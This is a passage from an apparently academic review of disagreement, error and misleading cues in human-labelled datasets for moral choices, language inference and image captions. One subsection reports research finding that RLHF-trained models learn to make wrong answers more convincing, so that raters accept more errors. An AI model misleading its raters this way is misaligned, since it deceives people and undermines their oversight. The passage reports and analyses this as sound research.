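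Participants in these experiments were laypeople with nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent. Many participants also dropped out before completing enough sessions. Nobody randomly varied how closely balanced a choice felt to each participant, so the link between closeness and instability is a correlation.

### When the dispute is about what matters

When people disagree about what to call a hybrid animal, a task owner can name the criterion, and most of the disagreement may disappear. Naming a criterion also works for the kidney choices, but there it settles the moral question. If the task owner told respondents to choose whoever would gain the most years of life, they would agree almost perfectly on many pairs, but only because the task owner had already made the moral judgment for them.

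People also expect moral answers to be more stable than other choices. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but that someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and defends it on Tuesday needs a reason. Two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, but a researcher who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell which one to discard.

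Sometimes the later answer deserves more trust. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later choices the better guide to their values. But they may instead have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case their earlier choices would be the better guide. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

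A third possibility is that the person has no preference. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing their moral views. Forced choices hide this, just as they hid the view that a hybrid was neither a crab nor a lobster. An "equally deserving" option would reveal it, although the hospital would still have to decide who gets the kidney.

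Collecting more opinions does not settle such a case either, because a minority who consistently give more weight to years of life are not making mistakes that a majority vote should remove. Boerstler and colleagues identify a further difficulty for researchers who want to learn one person's values from kidney choices or trolley-type dilemmas. Easy pairs reveal little about how someone weighs one consideration against another, because people with quite different priorities give the same answer. Close calls are the most informative, but people also change their answers to them most often.

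## Datasets written so that surface cues mislead

Researchers test language and image models with items in which a surface cue, such as a familiar word, points to the wrong label. Unlike kidney choices or crabs with lobster offspring, these items have an answer key, so researchers can count how often people who had no part in writing them recover the intended label.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) wrote contrast sets for ten language datasets and tested people on four of them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a collection of sentence pairs whose shared words can suggest a conclusion that does not follow. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) and *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) both use pictures with easily confused captions. The captions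 differ by one noun in the first and only in word order in the second.

| Items | Cue that misleads | Who labelled them | Score on ordinary items | Score on conflicting items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | Words left over from the opposite verdict | Researchers | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Claims and arguments (PERSPECTRUM) | An argument that reads the same but now supports the other side | Researchers | 91.5% | 90.3% |
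| Questions about people in a passage (Quoref) | The answer to the original question | Researchers | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| Questions about causes and effects (ROPES) | The answer to the original question | Researchers | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Sentence pairs (HANS) | Words that both sentences share | Crowd workers | 92% | 77% |
| Sentence pairs (HANS) | Words that both sentences share | Linguists | – | 97% (all HANS items) |
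| Generated pictures (COCO-Counterfactuals) | A caption that differs by one noun | Professional annotators | 79% | 67% |
| Photographs (Winoground) | A caption with the same words in another order | Crowd workers, votes pooled | – | 89.5% |

The rows use different scoring rules, and several of the gaps have causes other than conflict.

### Edits by experts and by crowd workers

The edits in a contrast set are small but usually change the correct label. In one film review, the editors changed "sick" to "happy" in the description of how the viewer felt by the end. They kept the remark that the film had received a bad review in the paper, which now conflicts with the viewer's verdict. In PERSPECTRUM, the editors changed a claim that pupils should wear school uniforms into a claim that schools should ban them. They kept the accompanying argument that uniforms emphasize social divisions, which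 opposes the original claim but supports the new one.

Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 original items from each of the four datasets and one edited version of each item, and nobody answered items they had edited. On three of the datasets, the edits lowered the score by three points or less. But with 100 items, the difference between two scores near 94% has a margin of error of almost seven points either way, so people could have made twice as many errors on edited reviews as on the originals without this test detecting it.

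The larger drop on Quoref may have little to do with conflict. Its editors changed some questions to ask for the name of a person's father instead of the person's own name. They also inserted sentences between a name and the pronoun that refers to it, and replaced common names with rarer ones. These changes make a question harder even when no cue suggests a wrong answer.

Model scores fell much more than human scores. In 2020, a classifier labelled 93.8% of the original reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the edited ones, and a reading model's score on questions that involve arithmetic fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. The human scores are evidence against the obvious objection that the models failed only because the edited items were harder or had worse labels.

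Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write the contrast sets themselves, because the distinctions the dataset is meant to test are hard to explain to crowd workers. If so, those distinctions may also be hard to explain to crowd workers who label the items. The high scores in the table come from specialists who already understood the tasks.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) reversed the usual order of annotation by giving crowd workers a label and asking for a text to fit it. Two workers were asked to rewrite each of 2,500 film reviews to express the opposite verdict, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers added a phrase or replaced an adjective. Others suggested sarcasm, for instance by putting "thriller-drama" in quotation marks.

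The researchers read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%, either because the verdict had not changed or because the text was spam. Two workers who edited the same review usually changed different words. Both had changed only about a quarter of the positions that either had changed, and this share fell from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. Workers can choose different ways to reverse a verdict and still agree on what the finished review says.

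Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three new workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers decided when the three disagreed. They discarded about 9% of the data, but this is not an error rate, because some of the discarded edits were valid. The researchers kept a pair only if they had valid edits of both its sentences for both new labels, so one bad edit could remove several good ones. Nobody tested new annotators on the remaining data.

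An edit that works against one misleading cue can strengthen another. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that crowd-edited sentence pairs strengthened two known spurious correlations, one between shared words and the label "follows" and the other between negation and "contradicts". If most workers reverse a label by inserting "not", for example, an annotator could recover the new label by noticing that word, without weighing any conflicting features.

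### When shared words suggest the wrong conclusion

In an inference task, annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence must be true if the premise is. Shared words are usually a good cue. In MNLI, a large collection that crowd workers wrote, McCoy and colleagues looked at pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the premise. The second sentence follows from the premise in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261, so someone who relied on shared words would judge 89% of them correctly.

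McCoy and colleagues built the HANS dataset from 30 sentence templates, generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each. In half of the templates, the first sentence implies the second, as "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". In the other half it doesn't, as when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". Both first sentences contain the same words, so word overlap doesn't show whether the second sentence follows.

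The team then recruited 200 crowd workers, who each judged 57 pairs and ten very easy control pairs, such as a sentence followed by an exact copy of itself. The team discarded the answers of the 105 workers who missed any control. Those workers had spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each pair, while the remaining 95 had spent 8.9 seconds. Even after this screening, accuracy averaged 76%. Three linguists who had never heard of HANS reached 97%, so people with the right training can recover nearly all the intended labels.

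The conflict between cue and meaning does not seem to have caused most of the workers' mistakes. They judged 77% of the pairs correctly when shared words pointed to the wrong answer and 75% when shared words pointed to the right one. People who relied on shared words would have done very badly on the first group and very well on the second. The language models of 2019 showed this pattern, scoring below 10% in most cases when the cue was wrong and near-perfectly when it was right. The workers may have found the sentences in both groups hard to read.

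It is also unclear how much harder HANS is than ordinary inference items. The comparison figure of 92% comes from Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, who pooled the votes of five annotators for each MNLI item. If individuals are right 76% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 91% of the time, which would nearly close the gap. But mistakes on HANS probably cluster on particular sentences, in which case voting would help less. Guessing correctly is also easier on HANS, which has two labels rather than MNLI's three.

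A careful reader can go wrong on one HANS item, which pairs the premise "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" with the proposed conclusion "The actors presented the professors".

On a first reading, the actors seem to have presented the professors, because "the professors" comes straight after "presented". Then the reader reaches "advised", which needs a subject, and only "the professors" is available. So the sentence must mean that the professors advised the manager before the actors gave some presentation. It doesn't say what or whom the actors presented, so the conclusion that they presented the professors doesn't follow. A comma after "presented" would have prevented the confusion.

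A reader can work this out and still accept the conclusion, because the first interpretation may linger. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". When asked whether Jerry had played the violin, some said yes, although the violin was in the attic. Another reader might understand the grammar but accept the conclusion as a reasonable guess, since the actors presented something and the professors are the only candidates in the sentence. The intended label depends on reading "follows" as "must be true".

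McCoy and colleagues had a similar problem with the answer key. MNLI has separate labels for a conclusion that the premise contradicts and one that it leaves open. Suppose the premise is that the judge helped the actor and the conclusion is that the actor helped the judge. The premise allows that they helped each other, but a listener would usually assume that only the judge helped. The researchers often could not decide between the two labels, so they merged them into "does not follow". This may partly explain the linguists' high score, since it removed a distinction on which they could have disagreed.

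### Pictures with two similar captions

Le and colleagues automated the whole process for pictures. A language model replaced one noun in a caption, for example changing "paper" to "book" in "a white dog sitting on a table next to a paper". An image generator then drew a picture for each caption, with settings that kept the two pictures as alike as possible. Professional annotators saw each picture with both captions and chose the caption that fitted better, or answered "both" or "neither".

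When a picture came from the original caption, annotators chose that caption 79% of the time and the edited one 8% of the time. When it came from the edited caption, they chose that caption 67% of the time and the original 18% of the time. Three people labelled a tenth of the pictures and agreed well with one another (kappa = 0.74), but annotators missed the intended caption on more than a quarter of the pictures overall.

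To find out why, the researchers examined 100 of the mismatches. In 66 of them, the image generator had failed to draw what the caption described, for example by leaving out an object or a small detail. In another 15, both captions were true because the two nouns could describe the same thing. For example, annotators were right to call two girls in a picture "two kids", even though the intended caption was "two girls". Four more pictures showed both things that the captions were supposed to distinguish. Only the remaining 15 looked like mistakes by the annotators.

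If those 100 are typical, annotators made a real mistake on about 4% of all the pictures. The low scores in the table mostly measure how well a 2023 image generator could follow instructions. The worst cases were captions that replaced one word for a person with another; about 45% of their pictures did not get the intended label. The most common swaps were "woman" for "girl" and "man" for "boy". The boundary between a woman and a girl is vague, so some of these pictures would have been borderline no matter how well the generator drew them.

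Winoground avoids faulty drawings by using photographs. Four experts composed 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". For each combination of photograph and caption, at least ten crowd workers judged whether the two matched.

The score of 89.5% is the share of items on which the workers, as a group, picked the right caption for both photographs. The group picks a caption if more workers say yes to it than to the other, so six yes votes out of ten beat five, even though half of the workers accepted the wrong caption. If each worker answered correctly 70% of the time on every pairing of caption and photograph, and ten workers voted independently on each pairing, the right caption would win about 95% of the time for one photograph and about 91% of the time for both. Individual workers could therefore have been wrong on nearly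 a third of their answers and still produced the published score. It is more likely that most items were easy for everyone and a few were confusing, but we can't tell from the pooled score.

Some of the confusing items had no strictly correct answer, and the experts required only that they themselves preferred the intended pairings. For "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass", one photograph shows a child looking through the glass and the other shows a child merely holding one. The caption can describe either but fits the first more naturally. Thrush and colleagues marked 24 of the 400 items as depending on this kind of preference or on a figurative reading. According to *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), other items require viewers to use common sense or to find small, out-of-focus objects in low-resolution pictures. A worker can therefore get an item wrong by missing such an object,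 without misunderstanding the word order the item was designed to test.

### Choosing items because a model fails on them

A computer can also search for misleading texts. It starts with a text that a model labels correctly and substitutes words, adds typing errors or inserts distracting phrases until the model changes its answer. The method assumes that these changes leave the correct label the same. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied 14 such methods to a standard collection of language tasks and had people check the output. About 90% of the altered texts were invalid or ambiguous, because the meaning had changed or because the text misled people as well as the model.

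In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) describe adversarial filtering, in which researchers collect candidate items and, without altering them, keep those where a model's prediction doesn't match the label. They agree that ordinary benchmarks have serious faults but think researchers should fix those faults directly. Filtering works against consistent labelling, one of their four requirements for a good benchmark, because it can keep items on which the model is right and the label is wrong.

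Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, that the model gives the true answer on a share a of items, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. If there are two possible labels, then among the items on which the model and the label disagree,

share with a wrong label = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The better the model, the larger the share of selected items with wrong labels. If 3% of all labels are wrong, that share is about 22% when the model is right 90% of the time, 37% when it is right 95% of the time, and 75% when it is right 99% of the time. Ambiguous items also accumulate, because a model will often disagree with whichever label the annotators chose.

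*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets with the help of 18 models. The filtered sets were harder, but they contained a disproportionate number of items on which the original annotators had disagreed. As a result, comparisons between models depended heavily on the most disputed labels.

Having people check the selected items again, as *Adversarial GLUE* did, is the usual remedy, and it helps a great deal but doesn't fully restore the original quality. In the example with a 95% accurate model, if the checkers reject 80% of the items with wrong labels and 10% of those with right ones, the share of wrong labels falls from 37% to about 12%, which is still four times the original rate.

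Checking also makes later human scores overstate how reliably people judge conflicting items in general. Checkers will tend to reject items with correct but difficult labels, such as the sentence about the actors and the professors. The remaining items are ones on which people already agree with the key, so new annotators will score well on them.

Gardner and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping models out of the process. They warn that editors who see a model's answers while they work will write items tailored to that model's particular weaknesses. HANS avoids it by deriving each label from the grammar of a template instead of a crowd worker's answer. Both methods can still produce wrong labels, but they don't select for them.

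Models can now check examples too. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had a language model write contrast pairs for an inference dataset by changing the premise so that the same conclusion received a different label. For instance, it moved two boys on a trampoline indoors, so that "The boys are outside" became false. Two model judges then checked each edit's size, naturalness and label, and the pipeline kept only edits that both approved.

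Because the conclusion stays fixed, words such as "nobody", which almost always signalled a contradiction in the original data, now appear equally often with two different labels. A system that reads only the conclusion gives the same answer to both versions, so it cannot get both right.

One of the two judges was the same model that wrote the edits, so it might accept its own mistakes, which weakens the check. Román Jaimes also checked the validation pairs by hand but reports no error rate for them. The judges were told to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene. If the premise mentions only a man and his dog, this rule makes "A cat is asleep" a contradiction. A person who had not been told the rule would sensibly answer that there might be a cat somewhere, and would be marked wrong. A researcher measuring how often people recover these labels would have to give them the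 same rule.

### Wrong answers that sound right

A polished but wrong answer from an AI system is also an example whose features conflict. People who know a subject tend to write about it fluently and confidently, so readers can often use style as a clue to whether an answer is correct, but a language model can produce the same style when its answer is wrong.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark the errors in the answers. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors when the wording was assertive. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. Developers commonly train models to produce the answers that raters prefer, and the researchers found preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive.

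Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied how training a model on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects the raters' accuracy in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or each solution to a programming problem. Both tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could tell when a rater was wrong.

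Training made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. This effect was unintended. Training rewarded answers that raters approved of, so a wrong answer could be rewarded only if the rater overlooked the mistake.

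Training a model on human approval is adversarial filtering with the roles reversed. A filter that keeps items a model gets wrong also keeps mislabeled items, and training that rewards answers people approve of also rewards errors they miss. In both cases, the remaining items are worse than a random sample would suggest. A rater who catches most errors in ordinary text may catch far fewer in text from a model that has learned to write for raters' approval.

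The models in both experiments are several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but people may be no better at spotting the mistakes that remain. The time limit also affected the results to an unknown extent. A programmer with time to run a proposed solution on many test cases would depend much less on how convincing it looked.

### A misleading picture beside a clear sentence

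*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether people can ignore a cue irrelevant to the label. Each of its 200 sentences contained a phrase, such as "kicked the bucket", that can be literal or figurative. Half of the sentences appeared with a picture of the sense used in the sentence, and half with a picture of the opposite sense. Annotators had to label the phrase from the sentence alone, on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. Under the guidelines, annotators who found the picture distracting were to work as if it were hidden.

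Six fluent English speakers took part, three who knew the purpose of the study and three who had only the guidelines. Each group labelled 100 sentences, 50 with a matching picture and 50 with a misleading one. The informed group had a kappa of 0.65 in both conditions. In the other group, kappa was 0.62 with matching pictures and 0.52 with misleading ones. This difference could be due to the pictures or to chance, and Omar and colleagues treat the question as unresolved.

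With 50 sentences per condition, the study could detect only large differences, of about 0.20 in kappa or 0.15 in the share of annotator pairs who agreed. When one of three annotators disagrees with the other two, the share of agreeing pairs on that sentence falls from 1 to 1/3. This would have to happen on about 11 of the 50 sentences to lower the average by 0.15. In the group that had only the guidelines, it happened on six, which lowered the average by 0.08.

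Even a true effect of 0.15 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, because chance would make the measured effect smaller than 0.15 in half of all repetitions. An effect of 0.08 would still matter to anyone who labels thousands of items, but the researchers would have needed about 175 sentences per condition to detect it about half the time.

Agreement is also an indirect measure of a picture's influence, because the three annotators would agree as much as before if the picture misled them all equally. A more direct measure is how often people chose the side of the scale, figurative or literal, that matched the sentence. In the published label counts, 265 of 300 labels (88%) were on the intended side in each condition. The margin of error on the difference is somewhere between five and nine points, depending on how strongly labels for the same sentence are correlated.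 The two conditions also used different sentences, so one set may have been easier. Still, misleading pictures evidently did not often make these annotators, who had been told to ignore the pictures, abandon the plain meaning of a sentence.

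## Disagreement and error in ordinary labelled data

Most labelled data were not designed to contain conflicting features. Researchers look for items in such data on which annotators disagreed or gave a wrong answer, then try to work out why. If conflicting features are often the reason, the results on hybrid animals and mismatched captions apply well beyond items designed to contain such conflicts.

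### Asking many more people

A split among five annotators may depend on which five answered. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this for natural language inference by asking 50 people about each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. People used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

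If everyone sees the same answer and differs only through random error, the judgments on a pair should follow a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten judgments per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one with as many curves as seemed necessary. They compared how well each predicted the ten judgments. A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the second model included another curve that covered more than a fifth of the judgments, and extra curves generally improved the predictions. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

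Probably somewhat fewer than 20% of pairs have two separate peaks of opinion, because answers can require two bell curves to describe them without forming two peaks. Two bell curves of equal size and spread combine into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Answers that pile up at one end of a slider can also require a second curve.

As with the stories about altered animals, people may disagree because they fill in missing details differently. To test this, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each, and showed people the two words, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the altered sentence. People disagreed more as they saw more text, with the variance of their judgments rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people generally agreed that boating may or may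 not involve picnicking. But after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group judged the sentence about picnicking false, while a smaller group still thought it could be true. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain more scattered answers, but not a second cluster. A paragraph gives people more to reason from but may still omit the fact they need.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels per item for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020). Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 sentence pairs from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. They chose pairs for which only three of the five original annotators had given the majority label. New annotators had to pass a test on easy pairs, which about 40% of applicants failed, and they continued to see easy pairs during the work itself.

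The majority label from 100 new annotators differed from the original majority label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the five original annotators had accepted that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that this did not follow.

Sampling only five people can produce this many reversals by itself. Suppose a pair has two plausible labels and a share p of the population prefers the first. When five people split three to two, the odds that the majority favours the first label are p³(1 − p)² to p²(1 − p)³, or p to 1 − p. The probability that a three-to-two vote disagrees with the population's majority is therefore the population's minority share. If that share averages 30%, asking many more people will reverse about 30% of such votes.

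The proportions are much steadier with 100 people. Nie and colleagues gave a random sample of items to 100 new annotators, who chose the labels in nearly the same proportions as the first group. The two groups had the same majority label on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs.

As with whether chess is a sport, a steady split in the group doesn't show that its members have steady views. The 100 annotators divided 50 to 50 over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute "is falling to safety", but each may have been certain or just guessing. The slider results count somewhat against guessing, because people who were unsure could have left the slider near the middle. Asking the same people again is a more direct test.

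### Asking the same person twice

Abercrombie and colleagues had crowd workers relabel texts after two weeks, including 50 inference pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In an earlier study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 speakers of German and English marked 96 texts as hateful or not, then did so again two to eight weeks later. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the uncertain photographs again after five months.

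| What people labelled | Delay | Match with own earlier answers | Match with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed inference pairs | 2 weeks | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Possible hate speech | 2–8 weeks | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Uncertain photographs (correlation) | 5 months | 0.79 | 0.67 |

On the inference pairs, workers disagreed with their own earlier label 27% of the time and with another worker's label 41% of the time. If there were no lasting differences between workers, these rates would be equal. They imply that about two thirds of the disagreement between workers came from individual inconsistency and the other third from lasting differences between them. For hate speech, inconsistency accounted for about 70% of the disagreement.

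These are averages, and the hate-speech annotators varied widely. The most consistent annotator repeated 92% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The least consistent annotator still passed every attention check, which used clear examples of hate speech, so they may have applied a much stricter standard in one session than in the other. Majority labels were more consistent than most individual annotators' labels, staying the same for 88% of the texts.

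People tended to change their minds about the same texts that they disagreed on with each other. Agreement between people and individuals' agreement with their own earlier judgments had a correlation of 0.62. Students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study showed the same pattern with everyday categories.

Expertise doesn't guarantee stable labels either. The expert who annotated Sumerian myths for Shvets had also written the labelling scheme. Across three rounds, five weeks to ten months apart, the expert's agreement with their own labels (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for each passage's function. In the one myth with enough changes to test, 60% of the passages whose label changed took the label of a neighbouring passage, compared with 25% expected by chance. The expert was probably unsure where one stage of the story ended and the next began, which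 is a problem of vague boundaries more than of conflicting features.

### Standing by a reason

A label that few people choose may be a mistake or a legitimate second reading. To separate the two, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four people with training in computational linguistics label 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The annotators could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

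A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it stood by their own reason. In one example, the premise stated that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the conclusion was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the conclusion could be true or false, because the premise gives only the lowest price, and all four accepted that reason in the second round. Another had called the conclusion false because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected this reason. "False" therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for it.

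| Stage | Labels with reasons | Distinct labels, summed over items | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Upheld by the person who wrote the reason | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Upheld by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or about 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. Since 129 wrong labels can't account for errors in 188 items, 188 is presumably the number of items with at least one reason that its writer did not uphold. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.5, so most of the variation remained. Agreement had to rise somewhat, because the procedure removes labels that people have rejected.

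The method can count a valid label as an error, because an annotator may reject a clumsy reason but still think the label is right. It can also miss an error if an annotator misunderstands the sentences in the same way twice. Reading other people's reasons can also change someone's mind about a question with two defensible answers. Standing by an old reason is easier than choosing the same label again, since someone can accept the reason and still prefer another label now. Annotators upheld 89% of their reasons, whereas the crowd workers in the repeat study reproduced only 73% of their inference labels, though the people and items differed.

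A label's popularity was an imperfect guide to whether it was an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them, and 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. When they ranked the labels by how few approvals their reasons received from the other three annotators, 47 of the 100 with the fewest approvals were errors. A random 100 labels would have contained about 15 errors.

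Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and concluded that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than item difficulty alone. In their model of whether people stood by their own reasons, the spread between annotators was 1.19 and the spread between items was 0.05, both on the model's scale. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators also differed in the labels they chose. One chose "neutral" most often, another chose "contradiction" most often, and agreement (kappa) between any two annotators was at most 0.41.

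The conclusion is weaker when annotators judge each other's reasons as well as their own. In that analysis, the spread between annotators was 1.08, only slightly larger than the spread of 0.97 between items. A lenient annotator may accept more reasons than a strict one without reading the sentences differently. Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasons unusually often, but Chew and colleagues point out that these pairs may share a shortcut, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences. Four annotators are also too few to show how much people in general differ.

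### Pictures too small to make out

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of 60,000 pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as cats and trucks. To build CIFAR-10H, Joshua Peterson and colleagues gathered about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 test pictures. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues had three online workers label each of the 50,000 training pictures and compared their answers with the original labels.

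A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label of three workers was wrong 9% of the time. At least one worker was wrong on 40% of the pictures. Had the errors fallen at random, at least one worker would have been wrong on 44%, so the errors clustered only slightly on particular pictures. All three workers gave the same wrong label to about 240 pictures, and the original labels are most likely to be mistaken on those.

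Workers most often confused trucks with cars, and confused animals mainly with other animals. Wei and colleagues also tested a version with 100 categories, CIFAR-100N, in which one worker labelled each picture and 40% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, a wrong answer was more common than the right one.

Wei and colleagues attribute many of the confusions to low resolution. A blurred truck that could be a car may lack the details that distinguish the two, rather than have features that conflict. The same problem arose with the textures that people could not make out in cue-conflict images.

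Carelessness probably added to the errors. Workers earned three cents for ten pictures, with large bonuses for doing more than the average number, and nobody checked their answers against the original labels before paying them. Some CIFAR-100 pictures also have more than one correct label, so a worker could be marked wrong for naming something the picture shows.

### Birds on the wrong background

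Waterbirds, a benchmark for testing whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds, contains deliberate conflicts between bird and background. Its makers combined photographs of birds with photographs of other places, so that in the training data most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, while a small minority appear in the opposite setting. The label is the type of bird. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that some of the birds are mislabelled.

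The added backgrounds can't have caused those errors, because the makers had to label the birds before they could put most of the waterbirds against water backgrounds. The scenery in an original photograph could still have misled whoever first identified the bird.

The same reasoning suggests that most errors are in the groups where the recorded bird type matches the background. A landbird wrongly recorded as a waterbird would usually have been given a water background, so it would be listed as a waterbird on water when it is really a landbird on water. This is an inference from how the benchmark was built, and a count of the mislabelled birds on each background could show it to be wrong.

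Even a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage in training. A bird classifier trained in the usual way learns to rely on the background and then fails on the minority of birds pictured against an unusual one. Many remedies therefore train further with extra weight on the examples that a first model gets wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures have an unusual background and 4% of the labels in each group are wrong. A model that uses only the background will disagree with the recorded label on 48 correctly labelled birds with an unusual background, but also on 38 mislabelled birds with the usual one. The remedy gives extra weight to a set in which 44% of the labels are wrong. Adversarial filtering of test items fails in the same way.

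Jo and colleagues measured the damage by adding errors to the labels. When they flipped 30% of all training labels, the accuracy of one remedy of this type fell from 88% to 53% on whichever group of birds it handled worst. They also tested a method that corrects each label by comparing the picture with similar ones, this time flipping labels only among birds in the wrong setting. Its accuracy fell from 88% when 10% of those labels were flipped to 7.5% when 60% were.

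Accuracy that low suggests that the classifier has learned the wrong rule. When 60% of the labels for waterbirds on land are flipped, most of these birds are labelled "landbird", which matches the background. The conflicting examples were the only evidence against relying on the background, and now most of them support it. Jo and colleagues' own method still reached 78%, but it needs a small set of correctly labelled pictures from each group as a reference. They chose the error rates to test training methods, so the rates don't show how often people mislabel such birds.

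Misleading cues and wrong labels occur together in some ordinary photographs. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, by how strongly they showed cues that often accompany a category without defining it, such as water in pictures of otters. Classifiers usually did better when the cue was present, but in some categories they did worse because the cue was more strongly associated with a different category. In those categories, the pictures with the strongest cues were often mislabelled or contained several objects. The cue may have misled the annotators, but a picture of two objects can also have two correct labels.

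### What tends to accompany a conflict

In naturally occurring data, an item with conflicting features usually has other problems too. A duck photographed in a field may also be far away and half hidden by grass. An annotator who calls it a landbird may have been influenced by the field or may not have seen the bill. Likewise, a sentence whose words and grammar suggest different conclusions is often badly written.

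Researchers have tried to separate such causes statistically, with little success. Chew and colleagues tested whether sentence length, shared words and similar features predicted departures from the consensus label. Only negation in one sentence but not the other did. It raised the odds of a departure by about a fifth, and this effect disappeared when they accounted for ambiguity. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure, but the researchers had identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves, so a strong relationship was almost guaranteed.

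Shared words could still mislead some people, because the result is an average over all pairs, and the errors shared words cause could cancel out the errors they prevent. The HANS test avoided this problem by scoring pairs where shared words mislead separately from pairs where they help.

In the hate-speech study, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran checked whether a text's length, offensive words, political terms or quotations were related to the agreement or stability of its labels. They found almost no relationship, but with only 96 texts they could easily have missed one.

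The way researchers choose items creates a further problem. Nie and colleagues selected their inference pairs because annotators had already disagreed about them, so the collection leaves out pairs with conflicting features that people label without difficulty. Finding conflicting features in, say, 30% of the selected pairs would be evidence that conflict affects disagreement only if the figure were lower among pairs on which everyone agreed.

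Deliberately edited items avoid much of this, because little else changes along with the cue. Researchers can also keep the items fixed and change the task. If a clearer instruction removes a disagreement, the disagreement can't have been caused entirely by a blurred picture or a rare animal.

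## Experiments on how the labelling procedure changes answers

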